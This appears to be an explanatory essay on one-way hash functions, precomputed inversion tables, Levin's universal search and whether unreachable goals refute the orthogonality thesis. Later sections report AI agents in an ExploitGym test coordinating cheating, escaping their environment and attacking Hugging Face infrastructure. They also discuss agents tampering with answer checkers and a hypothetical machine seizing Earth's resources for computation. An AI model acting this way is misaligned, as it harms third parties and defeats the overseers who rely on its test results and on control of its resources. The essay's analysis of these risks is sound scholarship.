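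Nobody knows of a trapdoor in SHA-256, so its designers may find it as hard to invert as anyone else does. A dishonest designer could plant a secret in a hash function, though. Bernstein and Lange imagine a manufacturer that picks two random gigabyte-long strings and alters a hash function so that both give the same output. The manufacturer then knows a collision that no small program could find. But any program for the altered function has to recognize the two strings, and anyone who inspects the most obvious such program will see them.

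### A table that does the work in advance

An agent with no secret can still gain an advantage by preparing. The simplest way is to evaluate the function on all $N$ inputs and store the results, sorted by output. Every later challenge then takes a single lookup, but the table needs $N$ entries. In *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Hellman (1980) showed how to store much less and still avoid most of the search.

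The method links inputs and outputs into chains and stores only the ends. It needs a rule for turning an output back into some input. For the toy hash function, adding 3 will do. Starting from input 2, the hash is 4. Adding 3 gives 7, whose hash is 3. Carrying on in this way, and doing the same from input 5, gives two chains:

| Start | Inputs tried | Outputs | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 7, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0 |
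| 5 | 5, 9, 8 | 6, 5, 7 | 7 |

Together, the chains contain all seven outputs the toy function can produce. The agent stores only the starts and ends, which are 2 and 0 for one chain and 5 and 7 for the other. Suppose the challenge is 6. It is not a stored end, so the agent adds 3 to get 9 and hashes that to get 5. Since 5 is not an end either, it adds 3 again, hashes 8 and gets 7, the end of the second chain. It then goes back to that chain's start, hashes 5 and gets 6, so the preimage is 5.

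With large functions, chains run into each other. If two chains in the same table reach the same output, they continue identically and the rest of one is wasted. For a table of $m$ chains, each $t$ steps long, Hellman calculated that about 80% of the entries are still distinct when $mt^2 = N$, and that longer or more numerous chains add little. One such table covers only about $mt/N = 1/t$ of the inputs. The attacker therefore builds about $t$ tables, each with a different rule for turning outputs into inputs. The memory $M$, the time $T$ for each challenge and the preparation are then roughly

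$$M = mt, \qquad T = t^2, \qquad \text{preparation} = mt^2 = N.$$

Choosing $m = t = N^{1/3}$ makes both $M$ and $T$ equal to $N^{2/3}$. In a small test with 1,024 keys, 20 tables covered 81.3%, close to the 80.7% Hellman expected.

Hellman's target was DES, the US standard cipher at the time, which has 56-bit keys. He estimated that a $4 million machine could finish the preparation in about a year and then find 100 keys a day for around $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search.

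For $N = 2^{128}$, the number of AES-128 keys or of 128-bit inputs to a hash, the formula gives

$$M = T = 2^{128 \times 2/3} \approx 2^{85.3} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{25}.$$

A billion machines, each taking a billion steps a second, would answer a challenge in about eighteen months. Storing both ends of every chain would take nearly 80 trillion 20-terabyte hard disks. The preparation still takes $2^{128}$ steps, as many as trying every key.

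| Agent facing the hash of a secret 128-bit input | Steps before the challenge | Memory | Steps after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the input | none | the input | none |
| Has a complete table | $2^{128}$ | $2^{128}$ entries | one lookup |
| Has Hellman's tables | $2^{128}$ | about $2^{85.3}$ entries | about $2^{85.3}$ |
| Starts with nothing | none | almost none | up to $2^{128}$ |

$C(f)$ leaves out the effort of discovering an attack, and building these tables counts as discovery because the finished tables are part of the attack. $C$ for AES-128 is therefore at most about $2^{86}$. Bernstein and Lange conclude that the standard conjecture of no attack below $2^{128}$ is false under cryptographers' usual definitions, even though the attack doesn't threaten users. For SHA-256 with 256-bit inputs, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about $2^{171}$. An agent that starts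 without the tables must also build them, so $C$ understates the computation it needs.

Hellman's method also needs memory for its tables. When Bernstein and Lange compared attacks by chip area multiplied by running time, the method had essentially no advantage over exhaustive search for finding one AES key, because the area that holds the tables could instead hold circuits that test keys.

Researchers have improved the trade-off very little since 1980. *Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) reduces the search time for random functions by a factor proportional to $\log N$, using small filters partway along the chains to reject false leads early. This is the first improvement of its kind, except for searches of only a handful of steps, where *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) matches Yao's bound. In experiments with up to about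 $2^{32}$ inputs, older tables needed 1.92 to 2.95 times as many evaluations as prism tables of the same size. If the gain keeps growing in proportion to $\log N$, it would be about twelvefold for $2^{128}$ inputs.

### Passwords and salt

Tables work very well when there are few possible inputs. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul point out that an attacker who considers only short strings can therefore use them even against an excellent hash function. Openwall, a project that develops password-security software, quotes a 2003 demonstration by Philippe Oechslin, who invented rainbow tables, an improved version of Hellman's method. With 1.4 gigabytes of data, he could recover 99.9% of alphanumeric Windows passwords from their hashes in 13.6 seconds. Naor and Sieradzki mention that in January 2026 the security company Mandiant released tables for recovering the 56-bit keys of an old Windows login protocol.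 Anyone who downloads such tables avoids the work of computing them, so an ordinary person with a laptop and the tables might well be faster than a much more intelligent agent without them.

The standard defence is salting. A website picks a random string, the salt, for each password, hashes the two together and stores the salt next to the result. The salt is not secret, but each one defines a different function, so a table built for one is useless for another. If the salt is large and random, an attacker cannot build a table for every possible value. Salting moves part of the random draw to a time after the attacker has written the advice, as theorists do when they replace a single hash function with a keyed family. It does not protect a common password such as "password", because an attacker can try that first with any salt.

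### What an agent knows and what it wants

A preimage can thus be trivial for one mind and hopeless for another of the same intelligence. In all of these cases the difference comes from information or equipment. The inverter's motive is not part of the definition of a one-way function. If two agents have the same stored strings, secrets, tables and computers, each can run any program the other can, whether it wants the preimage for its own sake or for a fee. So "equally well-resourced" in the comparison between $V_{\text{own}}$ and $V_{\text{paid}}$ has to cover information as well as hardware.

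An agent's goals can affect what it learns. An agent that has always wanted to invert a particular function may have spent decades building tables that a contractor hired this morning lacks. But this advantage comes from time and effort, and a client who paid a contractor early enough could get the same tables built.

Difficulty can also depend on how other people react to an agent's ultimate goal. Suppose the holder of a trapdoor will reveal it only to agents that have no ultimate interest in using it, and can reliably tell which those are. Then an agent that wants to read the messages as an end in itself will find it harder than one that would read them for money. But this difficulty comes from the holder's policy, and the owner of a paperclip factory could adopt the same policy toward agents that ultimately want paperclips.

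A goal can also contain the answer. If an agent's only ultimate goal is to print a particular 33-byte string, and that string happens to be one of the roughly 256 whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, the agent can produce a preimage without searching. An agent that wants "any string with an all-zero hash" could search for trillions of years without finding one, even though printing the same string would satisfy it too. The first agent succeeds because its goal specifies the string, and a hired agent would do just as well if its client supplied that string.

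## One search method for every goal whose success can be checked

An agent with no stored answer, secret or table has to search. In 1973, Leonid Levin proved that a single search method can solve any puzzle for which a program can check proposed answers. It is slower than the best method designed for that puzzle by at most a constant factor, but that factor is usually astronomical.

### Running every program at once

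Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* covers problems in which, given $x$, one must find a $y$ that is not much longer than $x$ and passes a quick test. For a preimage, $x$ is the hash value, $y$ is the input, and the test is to hash $y$ and compare the result with $x$. The paper is famous for its work on what are now called NP-complete problems, and it states the theorem about search without describing the algorithm. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his mentor, Andrei Kolmogorov, thought optimal search was too abstract but agreed to let him include it.

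As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the algorithm runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of $L$ bits a fraction $2^{-L}$ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program's code is the beginning of another's. The searcher checks each output, because most programs print rubbish, and stops at the first one that passes.

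An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase $i$, each program of length $L$ runs for up to $2^{i-L}$ steps. The next phase restarts every program with twice the step limit. Suppose the goal is to find an input that the toy hash function maps to 7, and the programming language has only three programs. Program A has the code 0 and runs forever. Program B has the code 10 and prints 3 after two steps, and program C has the code 110 and prints 8 after four. These step counts include checking the output.

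| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

B finishes in phase 3 and outputs 3, but the hash of 3 is 1, so the searcher rejects it. C finishes in phase 5 and outputs 8, which is correct. By then the searcher has allotted 53 steps. To look for a number's factors with the same method, one would only have to replace the check.

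### Why no specialist is much faster

Suppose some program of length $L$ finds a correct answer in $t$ steps, including the check. In the parallel version it gets one step in every $2^L$, so the whole search takes at most

$$T \le 2^L\, t$$

steps. Working in phases costs at most four times as much. The program finishes in the first phase for which $2^{i-L} \ge t$, so $2^i < 2^{L+1}t$. All the phases up to that one take fewer than $2^{i+1}$ steps together, which is less than $4 \cdot 2^L t$. In the example, $2^L t$ is $8 \times 4 = 32$, and the search took 53.

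Universal search works even if nobody knows the successful program or that it exists. The program's length does not depend on the size of the puzzle. If some program inverts a function in $n^3$ steps, universal search inverts it in a constant times $n^3$, plus a constant times the time needed to check the answers. This holds for every inversion goal, including the cryptographic ones, so one searcher can replace all the fixed-length inverters in the definition of a one-way function. If P = NP, universal search solves every solvable NP puzzle in polynomial time, even if the proof that P = NP supplies no algorithm. If a function has no fast inverter, universal search is also slow to invert it.

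An inverter's stored advice counts towards its length. Hellman's tables for a 128-bit key have about $2^{85}$ entries, so the slowdown factor in searching for a program that contains them would have an exponent larger than $2^{85}$. The search would do far better with a short program that builds the tables first, but building them takes $2^{128}$ steps.

Random guessing doesn't get around the bound either. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) considers a function that can be inverted only by trying all $2^n$ inputs. A machine that guesses the first $k$ bits and tries every possibility for the rest needs only $2^{n-k}$ steps, but its guess is right with probability $2^{-k}$. Dividing the time by the probability gives $2^n$ for every $k$.

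### A 20-bit inverter and a 10,000-bit inverter

Suppose a 20-bit program inverts some function in one second. Universal search then needs at most $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. That would be a good result for a method that uses no information about the function. But 20 bits is too few to store three letters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short.

A more realistic inverter might have 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of English. The slowdown is then

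$$2^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{3010}.$$

Even if the inverter takes a microsecond, the guarantee allows the search to last $10^{3004}$ seconds.

In practice the search would often end much sooner, because universal search includes brute force. For every string, some program prints it. Suppose the goal is to find a string with an all-zero SHA-256 hash, and the instruction to print takes 20 bits. A 33-byte solution then has a program of $264 + 20 = 284$ bits, so the search takes at most about $2^{284}$ times as long as one check. Direct brute force needs about $2^{256}$ checks, which is already hopeless. The generic method is therefore at most about 270 million times slower than brute force.

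It also means that a 10,000-bit inverter for SHA-256 would be useless to the searcher, which would find the answer by printing strings long before it ran the inverter's first step. The inverter would help only with puzzles whose answers are about 10,000 bits or longer, and for those the search would take at least $2^{10{,}000}$ steps.

Universal search is thus efficient relative to specialized programs, since none can beat it by more than a constant factor as the puzzles in a family grow. In absolute terms, it can still take a huge number of steps on a puzzle of a given size, even one that a specialized program would solve at once.

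The method also gives a single puzzle a difficulty of its own, which the definition of a one-way function cannot do. Levin measures how hard an answer is to find by the smallest possible value of

$$L + \log_2 t$$

among programs that produce it, with the time for the check included in $t$. A program that prints a stored preimage is fast, but the measure counts every bit of the stored string. The drawback is that the result depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-bit command for printing that particular preimage, finding it would look easy.

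### Paying once for a proof

Hutter, who also devised AIXI, found a way to avoid multiplying the whole running time by $2^L$. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct, and divides its time among three processes:

- One process gets 10% of the time and lists every proof in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same result as the specification and never takes longer than some bound $t_p(x)$.
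- Another 10% goes on calculating those bounds for the puzzle $x$.
- The remaining 80% goes on running the program with the lowest bound found so far.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

The middle term is the time needed to calculate the bound, multiplied by a constant. The last term covers the search for the proof and doesn't depend on $x$. Both constants are enormous. If the shortest proof has 10,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of $c_p$ is more than $10^{3012}$ steps. The proof search has to run only once, because the searcher can keep its list of proofs for the next puzzle. *The New AI*, a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, points out that an additive constant is generally better than a multiplicative one, but that either can make a method infeasible.

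Hutter's algorithm does not need a quick way to check an answer, because a proof guarantees that the program producing it is correct. His example is multiplying two $n \times n$ tables, for which he knew of no check faster than repeating the multiplication. In 2002 nobody knew whether any method could do this in only about $n^2 \log n$ steps. If such a method exists, his algorithm would match its speed to within a factor of five on large enough tables, as long as the algorithm's formal system can prove that the method works and how long it takes.

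The conditions are stricter than Levin's. The problem needs a formal specification, and Hutter admits that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. The program needs a proof that it is correct and a proven time bound that is quick to calculate. Without a quick bound, the factor of five becomes $5 + d_p$. Hutter cannot drop the requirement for proofs, because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones.

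These conditions are poorly suited to code-breaking. Hutter's algorithm could not use an attack that finds preimages for 99% of hash values but has no proof covering all of them. Levin's algorithm would use it, because it checks each answer regardless of how the answer was found.

### Goals without a reliable check

Finding a preimage is an ideal task for universal search because the check is fast and never wrong. Universal search also suits reading an encrypted message if the message is much longer than the key. The searcher can decrypt the message with each proposed key and look for readable text, which a wrong key would almost never produce. But if no solution exists, as with the output 2 in the toy function, the search never ends.

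The search method fits other goals less well. When success depends partly on chance, a single successful test may be luck, so *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to such problems. If the goal is the highest possible score, the searcher may not know when to stop, because a better answer could always turn up. Achille and Soatto restrict their main results to tasks with a reliable check and call this "admittedly narrow", since most real problems also involve learning from data.

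Trial and error is harder for goals in the outside world, because a searcher can discard a wrong string but cannot undo a badly designed paperclip factory. It would need a simulation accurate enough to check designs before building them, and Levin's theorem doesn't supply one. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies better to finding hash preimages than to making paperclips, even though only the paperclips are achievable in practice.

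### Different goals have different constants

The constant $2^L$ stays the same as the puzzles in one family grow, but it can vary greatly from one goal to another. Two functions might both have inverters that run in a second, one 20 bits long and the other 10,000 bits long. Universal search would invert the first function in under two weeks but would in practice never invert the second. A different programming language could shorten the second program, but there are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so making some programs short makes others long. Any reading of the strong thesis that relies on one planner for all objectives must account for this difference.

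Whether the constants must be large is an open question. Levin considers the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. He asks whether every algorithm for this can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm that cannot. He suspects the constants need not be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so he thinks they must have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. He admits that this is partly just a feeling.

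The argument shows that a general method can be good at many problems it was not designed for. It is weaker evidence that the constants are small for every problem. People choose which problems to work on, and as Levin notes, they build on the work of many others. A mathematician who can draw on centuries of results does not start from the blank state that the $2^L$ bound assumes.

Achille and Soatto argue that a system with unlimited computing power could solve every checkable task by brute force and learn nothing, so its success rate would be a poor measure of its insight. They propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or computation. By that measure, a blind universal searcher is hardly intelligent, although no specialized solver can beat it by more than a constant factor.

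### Learning which programs to try first

The searcher can divide its time by something other than program length. If it gives program $p$ a share $P(p)$ of the time, where the shares add up to at most 1, it needs at most $t/P(p)$ steps. It can use experience to raise the shares of promising programs. If it often needs a particular subroutine, it can give that subroutine a short name, which shortens every program that uses it. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, mentions this kind of reuse among the tricks used in Schmidhuber's first practical versions of universal search.

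Achille and Soatto calculate that learning halves the search time for every bit it saves in describing the successful computation, so a hint containing ten relevant bits makes the search about 1,024 times faster. A complete plan removes the guessing and leaves only the time needed to carry it out.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, apply the idea to sequences of moves. Their program learns from solved puzzles how likely each move is to be right. If it gives a solution of $d$ moves a total probability of $\pi$, it examines at most

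$$1 + \frac{d}{\pi}$$

positions before finding it. Consider a 20-move solution with 12 possible moves at each step. Uniform guessing gives a limit of about $8 \times 10^{22}$ positions. If the program instead gives each correct move a probability of 90%, the limit is about 165. On the Rubik's cube, their trained program needed only a few hundred such steps, compared with hundreds of thousands for earlier machine-learning methods.

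Language models can supply the probabilities too. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses a model's probabilities to decide which lines of reasoning to extend, with the same kind of limit on the number of steps. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) prompts a model for programs that fit a set of examples and treats the outputs as samples from a distribution over programs.

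In a preimage search, guidance could in principle predict the input one bit at a time. If it gave the correct bit a probability of 60% every time, the number of candidates for a 256-bit input would fall from $2^{256}$ to about $2^{189}$, which is still out of reach. At 90%, it would fall to about $2^{39}$, which a laptop could search. But guidance that good would itself break the hash. Solved puzzles are unlikely to provide it, because their inputs were drawn at random and one random input carries no information about the next.

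Guidance could help much more in finding an inverter, if a fast one exists. Suppose a 10,000-bit program can find SHA-256 preimages in a second, and a model trained on all of cryptanalysis gives that program a probability of $2^{-30}$. The search would then take about a billion seconds, which is 34 years on one machine or 30 hours on ten thousand. Claude's attack on HAWK suggests that learned guidance can already be very good when there is a weakness to find. However, guidance reduces only the time it takes to find the inverter, which $C(f)$ leaves out, and not the time the inverter takes to run.

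## Wanting, pursuing and achieving a hash preimage

An agent can want a string whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, search for it as well as anyone could, and still not find one. Having a goal, pursuing it, pursuing it as well as anyone could, and achieving it are four different things, so failing to achieve the goal does not by itself show a lack of intelligence.

| Agent | Has the goal | Pursues it | Pursues it as well as anyone could | Achieves it |
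|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would love to see such a string but never looks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tries the same wrong string again and again | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Makes the best use of all its knowledge and computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Happens to begin with a right string | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the standard in the fourth column: finding "the best possible program" for a given machine and environment, when the machine can do only so much computation before the world changes. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the best possible program for a machine that can evaluate it $2^{100}$ times has about a one in $10^{47}$ chance of finding an all-zero hash, as does any other program that never repeats a string.

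Some statements of the orthogonality thesis are only about pursuit. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) states it in terms of optimizers that "pursue any world state, possible or not". The agent in the third row of the table would be one such optimizer.

An agent can also be able to pursue a goal well but not do so. Anthropic reports that when Claude began working on weakened AES, it wanted to switch to a different cipher even after some encouragement. The same model later found the new attack, so it failed at first because it wasn't pursuing the goal well.

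### Success in general and success at one's own goal

Definitions of intelligence differ on how to judge an agent that fails to find a hash preimage. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had collected more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

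In the formal version, an environment $\mu$ is a computable process that sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards can never add up to more than 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, and $\ell(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, the agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-\ell(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

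Simple environments therefore count for more. The formula is a theoretical ideal, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) warns that it is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

One of the environments in the sum gives a reward of 1 for a string with an all-zero hash and 0 for any other. Describing SHA-256 probably takes a few thousand bits, so this environment's weight is less than $2^{-1000}$. Every realistic agent without a stored answer gets almost no reward there, so the environment hardly affects how such agents compare. Legg and Hutter argue against limiting an agent's computing resources, however, so the scale also includes AIXI, which has the highest possible score. Once AIXI had learned the rule, it could check every string before its first move.

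These agents all want reward, and the environment determines what earns it. An agent that wants only a preimage doesn't fit this scheme well. It would play chess brilliantly if winning brought it closer to a preimage, and otherwise might not bother to play. An examiner who wanted to measure its abilities would have to offer it computing time in exchange.

Other definitions measure success at the agent's own goal. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the notion that prevailed in AI research, which is that a machine is more intelligent the more likely its actions are to achieve its goals. Nobody can expect a preimage search to succeed, so an agent that wants only a preimage would have almost no intelligence by this definition, however well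 it planned. A thermostat, which Russell also counts as an agent, would be more intelligent. If a programmer changed the first agent's objective to making paperclips, its intelligence would rise sharply even though its planner stayed the same.

That seems wrong, and an example from Legg and Hutter suggests how to fix it. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says "Yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent need not succeed in any given situation, as long as it takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows. By that standard, a well-run search that finds nothing shows more intelligence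 than a lucky first guess.

They also suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. This definition works badly for preimages, because the solution may be only 33 bytes long and the whole difficulty is in finding it. Levin's measure handles preimages better because it also includes running time.

A goal's complexity is also a poor guide to whether an agent can achieve it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat an AI agent's efficacy and the complexity of its goals as separate dimensions. Finding an input that hashes to all zeros is a simpler goal than running an airline, yet people run airlines every day and nobody has found such an input.

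### What a capable agent would do

A highly capable agent whose only goal is an all-zero hash would probably start by estimating its chances. If it can run $2^{100}$ evaluations, brute force gives it one chance in $10^{47}$. If it also thinks there is one chance in a million that SHA-256 has a practical shortcut it could discover, nearly all its chance of success comes from looking for that shortcut mathematically. It would study the function and weakened versions of it, as cryptographers do, and check whether anyone had already published an answer.

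The agent would also want chips that only compute SHA-256, since they are far more efficient at it than general-purpose ones. And it would want more computers of every kind, both to test more strings and to run more copies of itself to work on the mathematics.

When would it stop? A contractor working for a million-dollar prize would stop very early, because one chance in $10^{47}$ of winning is worth $10^{-41}$ dollars, far less than the electricity. But if success is worth 1 to the agent and everything else is worth 0, then its expected score from trying $q$ strings is

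$$E[U] \approx \frac{q}{2^{256}},$$

so twice as many computers make the expected score twice as high. The score is minuscule either way, but the agent has nothing else to spend its resources on. An agent that ignored extremely small probabilities would see no point in the extra machines, and one with other goals would soon find better uses for them. So the impossibility of a goal doesn't by itself make an agent give up. That also depends on how it treats tiny chances and what else it wants.

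### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

An agent that always wants more computers could do great harm without ever getting what it wants. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits the best-known illustration to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. A machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over all of the Earth's resources to make more powerful supercomputers. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity on the way. That page credits Minsky only tentatively, but he certainly had the general worry. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned about goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought the slightest carelessness in designing such machines could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

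The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

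Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude. It did not require taking over the Earth. Most people had expected a proof to take longer. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

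Proving a theorem in Lean is like finding a preimage in that both are searches for a string that a computer can check. Even if each of the proof's 17 million lines involved only one choice between two options, there would be $2^{17{,}000{,}000}$ candidates, compared with $2^{264}$ strings of 33 bytes. Blind search would have been hopeless unless a vastly shorter proof exists.

Insight was decisive because mathematicians can build on partial results. According to Torres, one number theorist thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Anthropic had also reported that a research version of Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A preimage search has no comparable partial results. If SHA-256 is as good as cryptographers hope, finding a string whose hash begins with 100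 zeros doesn't help anyone find one with 101.

Minsky's story therefore fits a preimage better than it fits the Riemann hypothesis. His machine gathers computers because it lacks a better method, and for a preimage there may be no better method than brute-force search. Even the whole solar system couldn't supply enough energy or machines for a $2^{256}$ search. But an agent that maximizes its chance of success would still gain from each additional machine, so people would still be in danger.

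AI agents have already caused trouble when given tasks they could not properly complete. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in OpenAI's tests on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks accidentally had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of the test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that the agents worked hard to get better internet access without a specific plan for it, because it might be useful in general.

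### Finding a string and reading a message

The ExploitGym agents could hope to pass by cheating because a pass depends on what an evaluator records. Cheating can't achieve the goal "output $x$ such that $H(x) = y$", because tampering with the program that checks the answer doesn't change the hash of a wrong string. If an agent actually wants the checker to report success, tampering works, and the agent may never need to think about SHA-256.

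"Read this encrypted message" is also a goal about the world. An agent could achieve it by stealing the key, exploiting faulty software or persuading someone who knows the contents to reveal them. Suppose each of these three routes has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, and guessing the key has a chance of $2^{-128}$. The agent's total chance is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \times (1 - 2^{-128}) \approx 3\%,$$

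and the cipher's contribution doesn't show up until about the 39th decimal place. If the agent doubled its chance of finding a software fault, that would help it far more than any conceivable increase in the number of keys it could test.

AI systems are also good at finding software faults. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The vulnerabilities in these libraries were programmers' mistakes, which an attacker could exploit even if the algorithms had no flaw. Attacks on the algorithms themselves came later and have been much less damaging to systems in use.

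So greater intelligence can make it much easier to read a secret message even if the cipher is perfect. The exceptions are messages that can only be read by breaking the cipher, for example because the key no longer exists, no readable copy survives and everyone who knew the contents is dead.

An agent can sometimes get a preimage without computing it. If $y$ is the hash of somebody's password, the password is a preimage of $y$, and an agent might learn it by watching the person type. But nobody is known to have an input that gives the all-zero hash, so an agent that wants one has nobody to watch, rob or persuade. It has to compute the input or be extraordinarily lucky.

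### Bitcoin mining

People pursue an easier version of this goal on an industrial scale. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose payments go into a public ledger in batches called blocks. Anyone can compete to add the next block and earn newly created bitcoins. To win, a "miner" has to find an 80-byte block header that gives a small enough number when hashed twice with SHA-256. The header summarises the payments and includes some bits that the miner can vary freely.

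"Small enough" means below a target $\tau$ that the network sets. Each try succeeds with probability

$$\frac{\tau}{2^{256}},$$

and a lower target makes the puzzle harder. The toy hash function shows the effect. If any output below 4 counts, nine of the sixteen inputs succeed. If only 0 counts, three do. Bitcoin's software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing.

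In late 2025, miners were together trying about $10^{21}$ headers a second. Ten minutes at that speed gives about $6 \times 10^{23}$ tries, or $2^{79}$, so a winning hash began with roughly 79 zero bits, and the other 177 bits could be anything.

Nearly all the progress in mining has come from hardware. In Bitcoin's early days, a desktop processor might have tried ten million headers a second on about 100 watts. Bitmain's Antminer S21, a specialised mining machine, tries about 200 trillion a second on 3,500 watts. It is about 20 million times faster and almost 600,000 times more energy-efficient.

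Timo Hanke's *AsicBoost* (2016) describes the best-known shortcut in the algorithm, which speeds up mining by only about 20%. SHA-256 reads its input in 64-byte chunks, so an 80-byte header takes two. For each chunk, it first stretches the 64 bytes into a longer list of numbers, then mixes that list into the result so far. The stretching depends only on the chunk, so a miner who finds several headers with different first chunks and the same second chunk can stretch the second chunk once and reuse the list for all of them.

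Devising AsicBoost took insight into the structure of SHA-256, but the method makes each try cheaper without making it more likely to succeed. The same is true of specialised chips. Intelligence has helped miners enormously, mostly through engineering and finding cheap electricity, but they still can't tell which header is more likely to succeed.

A 20% saving is nevertheless worth a lot to a miner, because rewards are roughly proportional to the number of tries. Someone with a thousandth of the world's mining power wins about one block in a thousand, or about one a week. With 20% more tries, they win about 20% more often. Miners who don't want to wait that long can join a pool, which shares out the winnings and credits members for hashes that meet a much easier target. These near misses prove that a member has been working, but they don't bring anyone closer to the next block.

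An agent that needs all 256 bits of a hash to be zero gains nothing from getting only 79 zeros. A fifth more tries would raise its chance from one in $10^{47}$ to 1.2 in $10^{47}$. All the miners of late 2025 together would need about $4 \times 10^{48}$ years to make $2^{256}$ tries. Each additional zero bit doubles the work, so an all-zero hash is 177 doublings harder to find than a Bitcoin block. The improvement in energy efficiency from desktop processors to the Antminer S21 amounts to about 19 doublings, and the improvement from AsicBoost to about a quarter of one.

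## Whether these goals refute the strong thesis

If no agent can expect to find a preimage, however intelligent it is, there seems to be a quick argument against the orthogonality thesis:

1. No feasible computation finds preimages for the hashes of randomly drawn inputs, except with a negligible chance of success.
2. An agent can have finding such preimages as its final goal.
3. So no agent can achieve that goal, however intelligent it is.
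4. The strong thesis implies that for every final goal, some highly intelligent agent can achieve it.
5. So the strong thesis is false.

The first step is a well-supported conjecture. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of problems that are hard on typical instances, points out that no cryptographic task is possible unless one-way functions exist. Anyone who relies on modern encryption therefore accepts some version of this step. If SHA-256 turned out to be weak, the argument could use another function.

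The inputs have to be random because the thesis claims only that suitable agents exist among all possible designs. For any fixed hash value that has a preimage, some possible agent has that preimage stored.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, because people mean different things by "strong".

| What the strong thesis might mean | Do hash preimages refute it? |
|---|---|
| Any level of intelligence can have any final goal | No |
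| Equally intelligent agents succeed equally at all goals | Yes |
| Wanting a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty to achieving it (Yudkowsky's strong form) | No |
| One planner is efficient for every objective | Yes, if "efficient" means fast. No, if it means within a constant factor of the best method |

### Whether having a goal takes skill

Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and an agent can have a goal that it fails to achieve. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to find a way to trisect any angle with ruler and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. They had the goal, and their failure doesn't make them less intelligent.

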